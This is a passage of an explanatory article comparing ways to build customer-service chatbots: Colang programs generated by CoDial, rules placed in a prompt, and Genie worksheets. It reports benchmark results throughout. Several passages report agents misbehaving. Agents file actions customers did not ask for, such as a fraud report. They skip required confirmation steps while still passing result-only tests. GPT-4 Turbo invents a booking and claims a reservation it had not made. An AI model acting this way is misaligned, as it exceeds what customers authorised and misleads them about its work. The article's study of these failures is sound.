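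Some responses don't belong to any node. They are either global actions, such as returning a greeting, or fallback actions for messages that nothing else covers, such as replying "Sorry, I can't help with that".

CoDial converts the diagram to structured text and gives it to a large LLM, which writes the program. A second, usually cheaper LLM then runs the conversations. In the main tests, GPT-4o wrote the code and GPT-4o mini talked to the customer.

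Most LLMs didn't know Colang, so the researchers had to teach it in the prompt. They also tried letting the model search the documentation and training GPT-4o mini on pairs of tasks and Colang programs, but a prompt with examples worked best.

They compared two ways of prompting the code writer. In the free method, the prompt contains hand-picked parts of the Colang documentation and the diagram, and the LLM designs the program itself. For the ride task, the LLM wrote a separate flow for each kind of message. When the customer asks for a change, the chatbot asks for a name, and when the customer gives a name, it asks for the booking number, and so on. A customer who supplied everything in the opening message would probably still have to answer the questions one by one.

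The LLM also seems to have used Colang's variables incorrectly. It wrote `user said "My booking ID is {$ride_id}"` as if to capture the number, but braces insert a variable's value into a sentence rather than extract one from it. The flow that submits the change also uses `$ride_id` without declaring it global, so it couldn't have read a value set in another flow.

In the structured method, the researchers designed the program's architecture themselves. The prompt specifies how the LLM should arrange the code, which variables to keep and how to translate each type of node.

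### A conversation in the structured loop

Shortened, and with simpler names, the structured program for the ride task looks roughly like this:

```
while True
  when user said hello
    bot say "Hello! What can I do for you?"
  or when unhandled user intent
    $name = ..."The customer's name, or None"
    $ride_id = ..."The booking number, or None"
    $change = ..."The change they want, or None"

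    if $name == None or $ride_id == None or $change == None
      bot ask for next missing detail
    else
      if $result == None
        $result = await RideChangeAction($name, $ride_id, $change)
      if $result == "Success"
        if not $told_success
          bot say "Your ride has changed."
          $told_success = True
      elif $result == "Failure"
        if not $told_failure
          bot say "Sorry, I couldn't change your ride."
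          $told_failure = True

    # If nothing above produced a reply:
    await LLMGenerateOutputAction()
```

Suppose a customer types, "This is Ana Ruiz. My booking number is 102." The program first checks whether the message is a greeting, the only global action in this task. It isn't, so the LLM runs the three extraction instructions. They fill `$name` and `$ride_id` but leave `$change` empty, so the chatbot asks what she wants to change.

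She answers, "Pick me up at six instead of five." Now all three slots have values, so the program submits the change, gets "Success" and tells her.

Then she writes, "Sorry, I meant seven." The full program records which later results depend on each slot. When `$change` gets a new value, the program clears `$result` and the two markers for messages already sent, so the next lines submit the change again. Finally, she types "Thanks, bye." No slot changes and she has already heard the result, so none of the `if` statements produces a reply. The LLM then chooses from all the actions in the task, including the fallbacks, and should say goodbye.

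The extraction instructions are still written in English. The one for the booking number describes the variable, gives two example values and the current value, and tells the LLM to return a new value only if the customer's last message contains one. Ordinary code, instead of English, now determines which question comes next and when to submit the change. It always takes the same branch when given the same slot values.

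An English rule or condition in the diagram may become ordinary code or may need an LLM during the conversation. The code writer turned "Success" and "Failure" into simple comparisons, but a condition such as "the customer sounds upset" would still need an LLM. Bocklisch and colleagues describe a similar division in Rasa's system, where an LLM translates the conversation into a small command language and ordinary code carries out the business logic.

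The loop makes many LLM calls because it updates every slot after every message that isn't a greeting. The ride task needs three extractions each time, and a form with 20 slots would need 20. With Qwen 3, a small open model, the average cost was still only $1.63 per 1,000 conversations, and the most expensive task cost $3.96. Shayanfar and colleagues acknowledge that large diagrams may also slow the chatbot.

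### How well the programs worked

The main test used STAR, a collection of conversations covering 24 tasks in 13 domains, including banking and party planning. People played the assistant, guided by a diagram for each task. The researchers gave each chatbot a real conversation up to a certain point and checked whether it chose the same next action as the person had.

| System | Where the task logic is | Same action as the person |
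| --- | --- | --- |
| CoDial, free method | Colang designed by GPT-4o | 36.1% |
| CoDial without generated logic | Simplified diagram in the prompt | 43.0% |
| CoDial, structured method | Colang with a fixed architecture | 57.3% |
| The same, after refinement | Colang with a fixed architecture | 60.1% |
| SGP-TOD, with GPT-3.5 | Diagram in the prompt | 53.2% |
| SGP-TOD, with GPT-4o mini | Diagram in the prompt | 44.3% |
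| SAM | Diagram read by a trained neural network | 49.8% |
| AnyTOD | Hand-written Python and a trained model | 68.0% |

SAM and AnyTOD had an easier test, since their training included tasks with a similar structure.

Programs with the fixed architecture scored 21 percentage points higher than freely designed ones, even before refinement. The gap was nearly 27 points when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code. On these tasks, the freely designed Colang programs also did worse than GPT-4o mini given a simplified diagram and no program.

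CoDial's lead over SGP-TOD, the best earlier system tested under the same strict conditions, is less secure. The researchers had edited STAR's diagrams to match the recorded conversations more closely, for example by adding a reply for searches that found nothing. With the original diagrams, CoDial scored 51.1%, slightly below SGP-TOD's published result. But SGP-TOD did much worse when the researchers reran it with the model CoDial used.

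The 60% figure probably understates how often CoDial chose an acceptable action. The people playing the assistant were inconsistent about when to use fallbacks, and even nearly correct slot values raised the score only to 62.9%. But the test was also easier than serving a real customer, because the researchers reset the program's state after each turn to match the real conversation, so an early mistake couldn't spoil later turns. About a quarter of the program's calls to other software were wrong, which would be unacceptable for a bank.

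On MultiWOZ, a collection of mostly booking conversations, the main difficulty was extracting the slots. MultiWOZ has no official diagrams, so the researchers drew some based on example conversations. CoDial met the user's goal in 55% of the conversations, or 71% when GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model, ran them. SGP-TOD reached 72.5%, and DARD, which uses models trained for the task, reached 88%.

Given the correct slot values, the version with GPT-4o mini scored 75%, up from 55%. In conversations about a single domain, it scored 91%, up from 78%. So the generated logic usually worked when it had the right information, at least for one simple task at a time.

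STAR accuracy depended more on which model wrote the code than on which model ran the conversations. When GPT-4o mini ran the conversations, accuracy ranged from 48% with code by DeepSeek V3 to 60% with code by GPT-4o. Code by Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 52%, but only after the researchers corrected its syntax by hand. When GPT-4o wrote the code, accuracy ranged only from 57% to 60% across conversation models. Smaller models often failed to follow all the instructions for writing code.

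Even GPT-4o didn't always produce valid Colang. Of 96 attempts, 86% passed the syntax check, but only two of four passed on the worst task. Some of the failed programs closed `if` statements with end tags, which Colang doesn't use. When a program had a syntax or runtime error, the researchers generated another. The syntax check doesn't test whether a valid program asks the right questions.

### What feedback added

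CoDial lets a developer improve a program with instructions in English. The researchers told the LLM to make the `if` statements match the diagram, to correct which results a changed slot should clear, and to correct the checks for missing details. Together, these three instructions raised GPT-4o's accuracy on STAR from 57.3% to 60.1%, and most of the gain came from the third. Claude's programs hardly improved. Editing the diagrams helped far more, adding nine points.

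The researchers also tried to improve the extraction instructions for MultiWOZ. In one approach, an LLM rewrote an instruction, tested it on sample conversations and kept the change if the score rose. In another, the researchers made minor edits by hand to the instructions for tourist attractions, the domain with the worst results, such as listing the possible types of attraction. Both approaches raised, by about three percentage points, the share of conversations that met the user's goal. But the share in which the chatbot offered a suitable place fell from 77% to 72% with the automatic rewriting, whereas it rose to 80% with the manual edits.

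A developer can only correct a program by hand if they understand it. To compare how easy CoDial and SAM are to understand, Shayanfar and colleagues showed three graduate students who hadn't used Colang 50 conversation turns, along with each system's replies and internal states. The students rated CoDial 4.3 out of 5 for how easy it was to see how the system had reached its state, and SAM 2.5. They judged that CoDial's reply fitted the conversation better in 71% of cases and SAM's in 5%.

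SAM is a neural network, so it was an easy baseline to beat on readability. The students also had a general knowledge of computer science, unlike many of the lawyers and doctors CoDial is meant for. After reading a sample of generated code, they rated their confidence that they could fix a bad response at 3.3 out of 5, but they were not asked to fix one.

### How generated chatbots fail on other platforms

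The same problems appear outside Colang. In *Automating the Initial Development of Intent-Based Task-Oriented Dialog Systems*, Kharitonova, Pérez-Fernández and colleagues (2026) gave four LLMs real transcripts and asked them to write chatbots for an older, intent-based version of Rasa. Each LLM wrote one chatbot from English transcripts about bus times and one from French transcripts about hotel bookings, for a total of eight.

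None of the eight chatbots worked as generated. All had names that didn't match across files, such as `request_schedule` in one place and `request_bus_schedule` in another. Five had rules that contradicted the example conversations, and five had missing or unused replies. The researchers repaired these errors until Rasa accepted the files, then ran 50 scripted conversations with each chatbot. Seven chatbots completed none of the conversations, and the eighth completed 32%.

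The conversations typically got stuck in loops, with the chatbot repeating a question or never submitting a completed form. The chatbot that reached 32% could fail to finish a task despite a perfect score for recognising the user's intent. Its test covered only a narrow set of intents.

The team then made 93 small changes by hand, after which every chatbot completed at least 70% of the scripts. They had used the same scripts to find the faults, so the chatbots would probably do less well in new conversations. Nearly half the changes simplified the rules, often by using a single form to collect the slots, which is similar to the loop in CoDial. Two experienced Rasa developers who reviewed the finished chatbots praised the intents and example messages, but called dialogue flow the hardest part and said the generated rules still needed editing and testing.

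An LLM can also oversimplify a procedure. In *Turning Conversations into Workflows* (2025), Choubey, Peng and colleagues had models infer customer service procedures from past conversations. One real procedure accepted either a full name or an account ID, but the service bot's inferred version required an account ID, so the conversation failed when the simulated customer had only a name. Such errors are hard to notice by reading. When people checked ten generated procedures against the real ones, they agreed only moderately on which steps were right.

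Obvious errors of structure are easier to find. They affected 17.3% of 108 business workflows generated by GPT-4o in *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (2025). Extra training can nearly eliminate such errors without making the design right. In *Towards Improving Visual Chatbot Builders with Intent-based Copilots*, Lacic, Fribert and colleagues trained a very small model on about 38,000 dialogues from the messaging company Infobip's chatbot builder. Only 0.04% of its outputs broke the format or the builder's rules, but just 18% exactly matched the list of building blocks a person had chosen. Some of the others may have worked too, since there can be several ways to build the same dialogue.

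Newer models still struggle to write a complete specification at the first attempt. Fan and Ma (2026), in *CHATDIFY*, tested three recent Chinese models on 100 tasks for Dify, a visual builder for LLM applications. Ten of the tasks were conversational.

| Model | One attempt | With repairs after test runs | With planning, documentation, checks and repairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3.7 | 43% | 67% | 96% |
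| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 45% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 15% | 36% | 75% |

Fan and Ma distinguish three ways a workflow can be wrong: its steps may not connect properly, a step may have the wrong settings, or the whole workflow may run without doing what the user asked. Test runs were the most useful check. Without them, Qwen's success rate fell from 96% to 73%, while leaving out the checks that don't run the workflow lowered it by only three points. Qwen's full process used about ten times as many tokens as a single attempt.

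The 96% is probably too high, because the model that wrote each workflow also judged whether it met the request, based on only one test case. The strongest American models might need fewer repairs, but Fan and Ma didn't test them.

### Colang as a programming language

CoDial's success with Colang is compatible with the result of Stanford's booking test, in which hand-written Colang programs turned away most customers who gave details in their opening message. The two use the language very differently. In the Stanford programs, the opening message had to receive the right canonical form before any of the booking code could run. CoDial's loop uses canonical forms only for greetings and sends every other message to slot extraction, so "This is Ana Ruiz. My booking number is 102" works even though it doesn't look like a request to change a ride.

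After that, the program uses ordinary code with an explicit state to ask for the first missing slot. A developer could write the same loop by hand and, once it works for one task, reuse most of the code for the next. Shayanfar and colleagues say that other languages for controlling LLMs could also work, and that they chose Colang because it can detect intents and fill a variable from an English instruction.

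The loop also starts with the task already chosen. A restaurant's chatbot with several overlapping tasks would need another step to pick the right diagram. CoDial handles one diagram at a time, and in the MultiWOZ test the researchers gave it the active domains at each turn. They suggest that a future version could switch diagrams when its confidence in the current one drops, but they haven't built this.

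Someone also has to get the diagram right. STAR's original diagrams had no reply for a search that found nothing, and an LLM that translates such a diagram faithfully will omit the reply from the program too.

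## Do plain instructions in a prompt hold up better?

A developer can also do without Colang, put the whole procedure in the system prompt and let the LLM follow it. For the bank, the prompt might look like this:

```
You help customers with their cards and accounts.
Before you discuss a higher card limit, call check_identity.
If the customer isn't logged in, ask them to log in first.
If they are, ask what limit they would like.
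Politely decline to give investment advice.
```

These five lines specify the same behaviour as the bank's 22 lines of Colang, and a colleague who has never programmed could correct them. The restaurant booking needs only one sentence: "Ask for the restaurant, date, time and party size, skip anything the customer has already told you, and read the details back before you book." This covers customers giving the details in any order, and most corrections. Neither prompt depends on a canonical form, so the LLM can't miss the procedure by writing a synonym.

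The prompt also works well for unexpected messages. The customer with the stolen wallet gets a sensible reply after one LLM call, while Colang's normal mode needs three. A request for a higher limit takes two calls, one to request the identity check and one to write the reply, which is no fewer than Colang needs.

The few direct comparisons between the two approaches have had mixed results. In Shayanfar and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini with a simplified diagram in its prompt did better than freely designed Colang programs but worse than those with a fixed architecture. Most of the evidence comes from tests of prompts alone, which measure how well models follow written rules as the rules grow in number, conflict with each other or fall further back in the conversation.

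### Up to 20 rules in a game

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, took the system prompt of a real text adventure game and added one to 20 if-then rules, each telling the model to output particular text under a particular condition. The researchers sent one message to trigger each rule, in random order, and checked the replies with simple functions. A conversation counted as a success only if the model obeyed every rule.

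The test used 100 conversations for each number of rules. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3 answer directly, while o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 reason before answering. All five models followed a few rules reasonably well, but their success rates approached zero as rules were added. o3-mini held up better than GPT-4o. The rules didn't contradict one another, and nobody was trying to trick the models.

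Real prompts contain enough rules for this to matter. Mu and colleagues found an average of 5.1 rules per prompt in two public collections of chatbots, OpenAI's GPT Store and HuggingChat. They counted only instructions that a model either clearly obeys or clearly breaks, such as answering in English, and excluded ones like being funny.

Requiring success on every rule is a harsh measure because small error rates compound, as they do over the turns of a booking conversation. If errors were independent, a model that passed just 1% of the 20-rule conversations could still be obeying about four rules in five.

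Real customers seldom trigger 20 rules in one conversation, so most would have a better experience than these scores imply. The test also combines two difficulties, a long list of rules and a long conversation, because every rule needs its own message. A conversation with 20 rules therefore has at least 20 turns, and a model may fail for either reason.

### Too many rules

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested models without a conversation and varied only the number of instructions. In their test, IFScale, a model must write a business report that includes up to 500 given words, and its score is the share of those words that appear. The best of 20 models included 68% of the words when given 500. Models tended to follow instructions near the start of the list more often, which is a reason to put the most important rules first.

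*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review of this research, reports that the models also lost accuracy in different ways. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a certain number of instructions and then deteriorated quickly, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily.

Newer models do much better on this test. Arize, a company that sells monitoring software for LLM applications, repeated it in May 2026. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* reports perfect scores on 500 words, so the company lengthened the list. With 5,000 words, GPT-5.5 included 99% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 included about half. DeepSeek V4 Pro started dropping words at around 750.

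But including a word is about the easiest instruction to follow, and Arize acknowledges that its result doesn't prove that models follow every other kind. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) used a more varied list and a stricter score. It tested five models on writing a short essay that had to meet between 10 and 160 rules. Five of the rules fixed the word count, the number of paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The others required or prohibited particular words. The table shows the share of essays that broke no rule, from 160 attempts per cell.

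| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

The two results differ partly because Arize scored the share of instructions followed, while Eliav required all of them. If errors were independent, Claude Sonnet 5's 23.8% success rate with 40 rules would correspond to obeying each rule about 96.5% of the time. At that rate, the model should have written about nine perfect essays with 80 rules, but it wrote none. The individual rules had therefore also become harder to obey, perhaps because a short essay has little room for 80 demands. Eliav didn't test the most expensive models, which might have done better.

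The format of the rules made little difference. Eliav tried bulleted lists, plain lines, prose and tables, and none was reliably best, although Gemini 3.5 Flash did much worse with prose and tables once there were 40 rules. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models and hurt two others.

A much shorter list can cause trouble too. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models and found that none could reliably satisfy more than five or six constraints at once. Constraints on structure failed about twice as fast as constraints on wording. Models follow some rules much less often when others are added. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro kept its lines of Python code within a length limit 99% of the time when that was the only rule, but 20% of the time with five more. Claude 3.5 fell from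 97% to 2%.

In all these tests, every rule applies to the same piece of text. In a bank's prompt, the rule about card limits is irrelevant while a customer is asking about a lost card. *LIFT* (2026) comes closer to this, using documents in which some constraints apply only to particular sections. When the number of constraints per section stayed the same, constraints elsewhere in the document only mildly affected the strongest models, but smaller models kept getting worse. A long prompt may therefore be much less of a problem for a bank that uses a flagship model, if few of the rules apply at any one time.

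### Rules that conflict

Some instructions are hard to follow because they conflict with something else. The most common conflict is between the system prompt and the user. In one of Mu and colleagues' tests, the system prompt tells an assistant to write sales emails and avoid other topics. The user asks it to email Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, for help with cancelling an Apple TV subscription, which isn't a sales task. GPT-4o declined, but the small model Llama 3.1 (8B) wrote the email.

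Models that reason before answering seem to be better at finding the relevant rule than at settling such conflicts. In a test where Mu and colleagues filled the conversation with unrelated tasks, the reasoning model o3-mini followed its system prompt 81.5% of the time and GPT-4o 54.6%. On two sets of deliberate conflicts, many of them written as attacks, the two models scored within two percentage points of each other. However, GPT-4o already scored 92% and 86% on those sets, which left less room for improvement, and DeepSeek's reasoning model beat its non-reasoning model on both.

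A developer can also write two rules that contradict each other. Suppose one line of the bank's prompt limits replies to two sentences, and another requires the assistant to state all the fees before a customer applies for a card. If the fees don't fit into two sentences, no model can obey both rules. A better model may guess more sensibly which rule matters more to the bank, but somebody at the bank should decide. Colang doesn't prevent this mistake either, although its priorities let the author specify which flow takes precedence. In a prompt, the developer can do this only by adding another sentence, such as "The rule about fees comes first", which the model then has to follow too.

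Contradictions are easy to miss, even for specialists. Researchers at Princeton checked 50 airline tasks from a well-known test of customer service agents and kept only 26. According to *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the problems with the others included expected answers that broke the airline's policy, such as cancelling a flight that the agent wasn't allowed to cancel.

### Rules that fade over a long conversation

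A model can also obey a rule at the start of a conversation and break it later. Kutomanov describes three tests of this. In MMMT-IF, from 2024, users gave a model up to six lasting requirements over a 20-turn conversation. On average, three models met 81% of the requirements in force at the first turn and 64% at the twentieth. Conversations in Multi-IF lasted only three turns, but the score of OpenAI's o1-preview still fell from 87.7% to 70.7%.

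In both tests, the number of requirements grew along with the conversation, so the drop wasn't all due to forgetting. SEQUOR, from 2026, separates the two causes and shows that accuracy falls over a long conversation even with a single requirement. Between the first and last turns of a 50-turn conversation, it fell by more than 11% with one requirement throughout, and by more than 38% with several from the beginning.

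Repeating the rules partly remedies this kind of failure. In MMMT-IF, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share that the models met by 22 percentage points. The models could follow many of the requirements but had lost track of them among the earlier messages. A bank's software could easily repeat its most important rules with every message, though this would make the input longer.

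However, a prompt has no equivalent of Colang's `$verified` variable. The LLM has to work out from the conversation whether the customer has passed the identity check, and a customer may insist that they already have. The bank can add the result to the model's input at each turn, but that requires code to track the state.

The type of rule also matters. *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of long conversations with many constraints, found that models met only 37.5% of the constraints that a program could check, which were mostly about format, but 90.6% of requirements such as keeping to a persona or staying within a subject. This is encouraging for companies, whose rules often resemble the second kind, but such requirements are usually tested with an LLM as judge, which can overstate compliance. Kutomanov cites a test with ten instructions in which an LLM judge passed 65.7% of the answers, while a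 program that checked the same requirements passed 21.3%.

### A whole company policy

A customer service policy combines all these difficulties. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a test of customer service agents released by Sierra, a company that builds them. The test puts a shop's or an airline's entire written policy in the system prompt and gives the model tools to look up and change records. Another LLM plays the customer. In one airline task, the customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook. A run succeeds if the agent leaves the database in the correct state and gives the customer the necessary information.

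GPT-4o, the best model at the time, succeeded in 61.2% of runs for the shop and 35.2% for the airline. It relied on a long input instead of flows. The agent's side of a shop task cost $0.38, and 96% of that was for input, mainly the policy and tool descriptions.

#### Success on every run

An average score can hide a chatbot that gives different customers different answers to the same request. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task. If it succeeds in *c* out of *n* runs, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*:

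```
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all tasks
```

A model that succeeds in three of four runs scores 75% for *k* = 1, 50% for *k* = 2 and 0% for *k* = 4.

GPT-4o's score for the shop fell from 61.2% on one run to less than 25% when it had to succeed on all eight runs. If all the tasks had been equally difficult, the score would have fallen to about 2%. The model was evidently more reliable on some tasks than others, so a developer could find the less reliable ones by running each test conversation several times.

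#### Whether the policy made a difference

A correct result doesn't prove that the model followed the policy. When Yao and colleagues deleted the policy from the prompt, GPT-4o's success rate on the shop tasks dropped only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so common sense was enough for most of the tasks it could do. The airline has more arbitrary rules, such as baggage allowances that depend on both membership and cabin, and there the rate dropped from 33.2% to 10.8%. The weaker GPT-3.5 scored about 10% on the airline tasks with or without the policy, so it can hardly have used it.

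The agent also failed more often by getting details or information wrong than by breaking rules. Of 36 failed conversations with the shop, 55% involved a wrong detail or wrong information, such as choosing the wrong lamp from the stock list. A quarter involved a wrong decision, often because the model had missed a rule. In one case, the policy allowed only one exchange per order and required the agent to collect all the items first, but GPT-4o exchanged one item and then couldn't exchange the other. In most of the remaining cases, the agent dealt with only part of a request.

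#### How current models do

According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, the best models now regularly succeed in more than 80% of runs on the older airline, shop and telecoms tasks. They are less consistent than this suggests. *PolicyGuard* (2026) put the policy in the system prompt and ran each task in a revised version of the airline test four times. GPT-5.4 succeeded all four times on only about 46% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on about 72%.

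Some of these failures may come from flaws in the test. Princeton found errors in the original airline tasks, and Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announced corrections in 2026. *J-tau* (2026) reports that some tasks still have no valid solution or more than one. On the 26 tasks that Princeton judged sound, the most accurate agent succeeded 83.1% of the time.

Sierra has also added a harder test, based on a fictional bank with 698 internal documents. The bank's policies are too long to fit conveniently in a prompt, so the agent has to search for the relevant ones. In one task, a customer disputes a transaction and asks for a higher credit limit. The policies for these requests affect each other, and the agent has to handle the requests in the right order. Later, the customer makes a claim that contradicts the policy, and the agent has to keep following the policy.

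| Test | Model | Success on one run | Success on all four runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline, 2024 | GPT-4o | 35.2% | not given |
| Airline, June 2026 | GPT-5.4 | not given | about 46% |
| Airline, June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not given | about 72% |
| Bank, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Bank, later in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| Bank, latest result | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | not given |

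The last row comes from the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, where Artificial Analysis ranks models using its own runs of the test. The top score has doubled since March, but the best model still fails about half the time.

Finding the right documents is only part of the difficulty. When Sierra gave them to the models in March, the best score was still about 40%. Some models took all the correct steps and then added one that the customer hadn't asked for, such as filing a fraud report when the customer only wanted a new card.

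The same pattern appears in office work that doesn't involve a customer. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis tested agents on 657 business workflows with rules the agents must not break. GPT-6 Astra completed 41.6% of the workflows without breaking a rule, and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 32.1%.

### The right result by the wrong procedure

Sierra's tests mostly check the final database, so an agent can skip a required step and still pass. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of an agent that returns an item without asking the customer to confirm. *SOPBench* (2025), which tests whether agents follow standard operating procedures, also criticises earlier tests for mainly measuring whether agents completed the task.

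*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores the result and the procedure separately. Its 120 customer service tasks cover six regulated fields, including banking and insurance, and their required steps come from actual regulations. For example, when a customer reports an unauthorised transaction by phone, US rules require a bank that wants written confirmation to say so during the call and give an address. An agent that skips this step can still file the same dispute as one that follows it.

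Across seven models, 69.3% of the runs ended with the right result, but only 13.8% also followed the procedure, so four out of five runs with the right result had broken at least one rule.

The standard is strict because a single failed requirement, however minor, fails the whole run. An LLM judged the requirements about wording, and Yu and colleagues stress that failing their test doesn't prove a company has broken the law. Even so, the gap is too wide to dismiss. A bank that checked only whether disputes reached the right database could conclude that its chatbot worked about two-thirds of the time and never discover that notices were missing.

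One required step, getting the customer's confirmation before filing a dispute, did not depend on the model following instructions. In the standard setup, the agent has no tool for filing. It can only draft a dispute, which separate software files after the customer confirms the details. A Colang flow could similarly send the notice about the letter word for word before asking for confirmation, as long as the LLM recognised the request and the flow started.

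Another option is to keep the policy in English and have an LLM separately check that the agent follows it. *PolicyGuard* adds a second call to the same model, which compares the agent's behaviour with the policy and the conversation. This raised the share of airline tasks that succeeded on all four runs by 12 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and six for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because both calls use the same model, the improvement came from using one of them only to check the rules. Even with the check, GPT-5.4 failed at least one of the four runs on about two in five tasks.

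## Do declarative specifications hold up better?

When a company puts a whole procedure in a prompt, the LLM has to keep track of the rules and the conversation and choose each next step. A declarative specification leaves the LLM much less to do. The company states what information a task needs and what should happen once the chatbot has it, and an ordinary program determines what to ask next.

The best-tested example is Genie, whose Stanford developers also tried the restaurant booking in NeMo Guardrails. *Controllable and Reliable Knowledge-Intensive Task-Oriented Conversational Agents with Declarative Genie Worksheets* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the same paper, describes the full design and reports tests with real users.

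### A worksheet for the booking

A Genie developer fills in a table called a worksheet, with one row for each field, Genie's name for a slot. For the restaurant booking, a slightly simplified worksheet might look like this:

| Field | Type | Applies if | Ask for it? | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `restaurant` | `Restaurant` | always | Yes | |
| `date` | date | always | Yes | |
| `time` | time | always | Yes | |
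| `party_size` | whole number | always | Yes | |
| `deposit_ok` | yes or no | `party_size > 8` | Yes | If no, explain the rule and close the worksheet |
| `seating` | text | always | No, but note it if offered | |
| `confirm` | confirmation | always | Yes | If no, close the worksheet |

The worksheet also has its own action, which makes the booking once every required field has a value. Each field has a short English description to help the LLM recognise it in a message.

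The `restaurant` field has as its type a second worksheet, which describes a database of restaurants, so the customer can search for a place in the middle of a booking and the result goes straight into the field. A confirmation field blocks the booking until the customer has agreed to all the details.

To collect a phone number too, the developer adds one row to the worksheet, while the same change takes nine lines in Stanford's Colang loop program. But the developer also has to write the booking function in Python, connect the database and supply a few example translations for the LLM.

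### From a message to a reply

Suppose a customer writes, "Somewhere romantic for ten on Friday, please." In the first of two LLM calls, the model translates the message into statements that change the dialogue state. Roughly, these would be:

```
book_table_1 = BookTable(date="Friday", party_size=10)
answer = Answer("romantic restaurants")
```

For this call, the LLM receives only the current state and the previous exchange, so it doesn't have to search a long transcript for the date. A separate component turns the question about romantic restaurants into a database query.

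Genie's runtime then applies a fixed policy, which is the same for every task:

1. Answer the customer's question, or ask for a detail that the question lacks.
2. For each newly filled field, ask for confirmation if the worksheet demands it. Otherwise run the field's action.
3. Run the action of any worksheet that is now complete.
4. Ask for the first required field that is still empty.

The policy produces short formal instructions called agent acts. The five kinds of act report a result, confirm a value, say a set sentence, propose a new task or ask for a field. Here the runtime produces one act that reports the restaurants it found and another that asks which one to book. In the second call, the LLM puts these into words, such as "Luna and Chez Paul are both popular with couples. Which would you like?"

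The customer replies, "Luna, at seven. Actually, make it Saturday." The LLM fills in the restaurant and time and overwrites the date. The party is larger than eight, so the deposit row now applies, and the next act is to ask about the deposit.

The LLM does not control when the booking is sent or whether the customer confirms it first. It can still misread a message, and it could word a reply badly, because the second call only instructs it to keep to the acts.

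### Bank, trip and trivia

Joshi and colleagues first tested Genie on three domains of StarV2, a revised version of the STAR conversations used to test CoDial. They picked these domains because the chatbot's next step depends on the user's earlier answers. For instance, a customer who reports bank fraud but doesn't know their account number has to answer security questions instead.

The F1 scores below penalize both wrong and missed actions by the chatbot. For the two rows without Genie or training, the researchers wrote the policy in English and gave it to the model along with the dialogue state.

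| System | Bank | Trip | Trivia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 (70B), policy in the prompt | 48.9 | 41.7 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, policy in the prompt | 55.1 | 42.7 | 82.5 |
| AnyTOD, trained model with a hand-written policy | 65.0 | 62.9 | 86.3 |
| Genie with Llama 3.1 (70B) | 82.1 | 75.9 | 82.2 |
| Genie with GPT-4o mini | 82.5 | 80.5 | 90.3 |
| Genie with GPT-4 Turbo | 82.5 | 83.4 | 92.7 |

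Genie raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 27 points on bank tasks and 41 on trips, but by only 10 on trivia, where the model already did well. With Genie, the choice of model made almost no difference on bank tasks, but GPT-4 Turbo still beat Llama by 7.5 points on trips and 10.5 on trivia. The cheap GPT-4o mini with Genie beat GPT-4 Turbo without it in all three domains, so writing a worksheet may let a developer use a smaller model.

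The researchers attribute most of the remaining errors to the test. In one bank conversation, the person playing the assistant should have asked again for the customer's date of birth but asked for their mother's maiden name instead. Genie asked for the date of birth and was marked wrong.

The bank policy took nine lines in Genie, compared with 31 in AnyTOD. Still, StarV2 tasks are small. None of the three needed more than ten fields or involved a database.

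### Sixty-two people, three applications

For the harder user study, Joshi and colleagues built three assistants with real data: one that books restaurants listed on Yelp, one that submits support tickets to a university, and one that enrols students in courses. They recruited 42 people online for the first two and 20 university students for the third. Each person used either Genie or GPT-4 Turbo with function calling, in which the model itself determines when the booking or submission software runs. Both systems used the same model and the same database search tool.

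| | Restaurant | Tickets | Courses | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goals completed, GPT-4 Turbo | 54.5% | 0% | 10% | 21.8% |
| Goals completed, Genie | 91.6% | 80% | 80% | 82.8% |
| Correct acts, GPT-4 Turbo | 57.7% | 67.6% | 77.8% | 69.1% |
| Correct acts, Genie | 92.5% | 82.5% | 92.9% | 89.2% |

Each application had only about ten people per system, so the individual percentages are rough. The overall difference is far too large to be due to chance, though the researchers judged their own system's conversations.

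GPT-4 Turbo often submitted forms too early or skipped the confirmation. It also invented information in 16 of 31 conversations. One participant asked for a table at the best barbecue place in San Francisco. The model collected the date, time and party size, then read back a booking for a restaurant called "Best BBQ in San Francisco". It named an actual restaurant only after saying it had made the reservation. A Genie field of type `Restaurant` needs a record from the database, which should prevent this.

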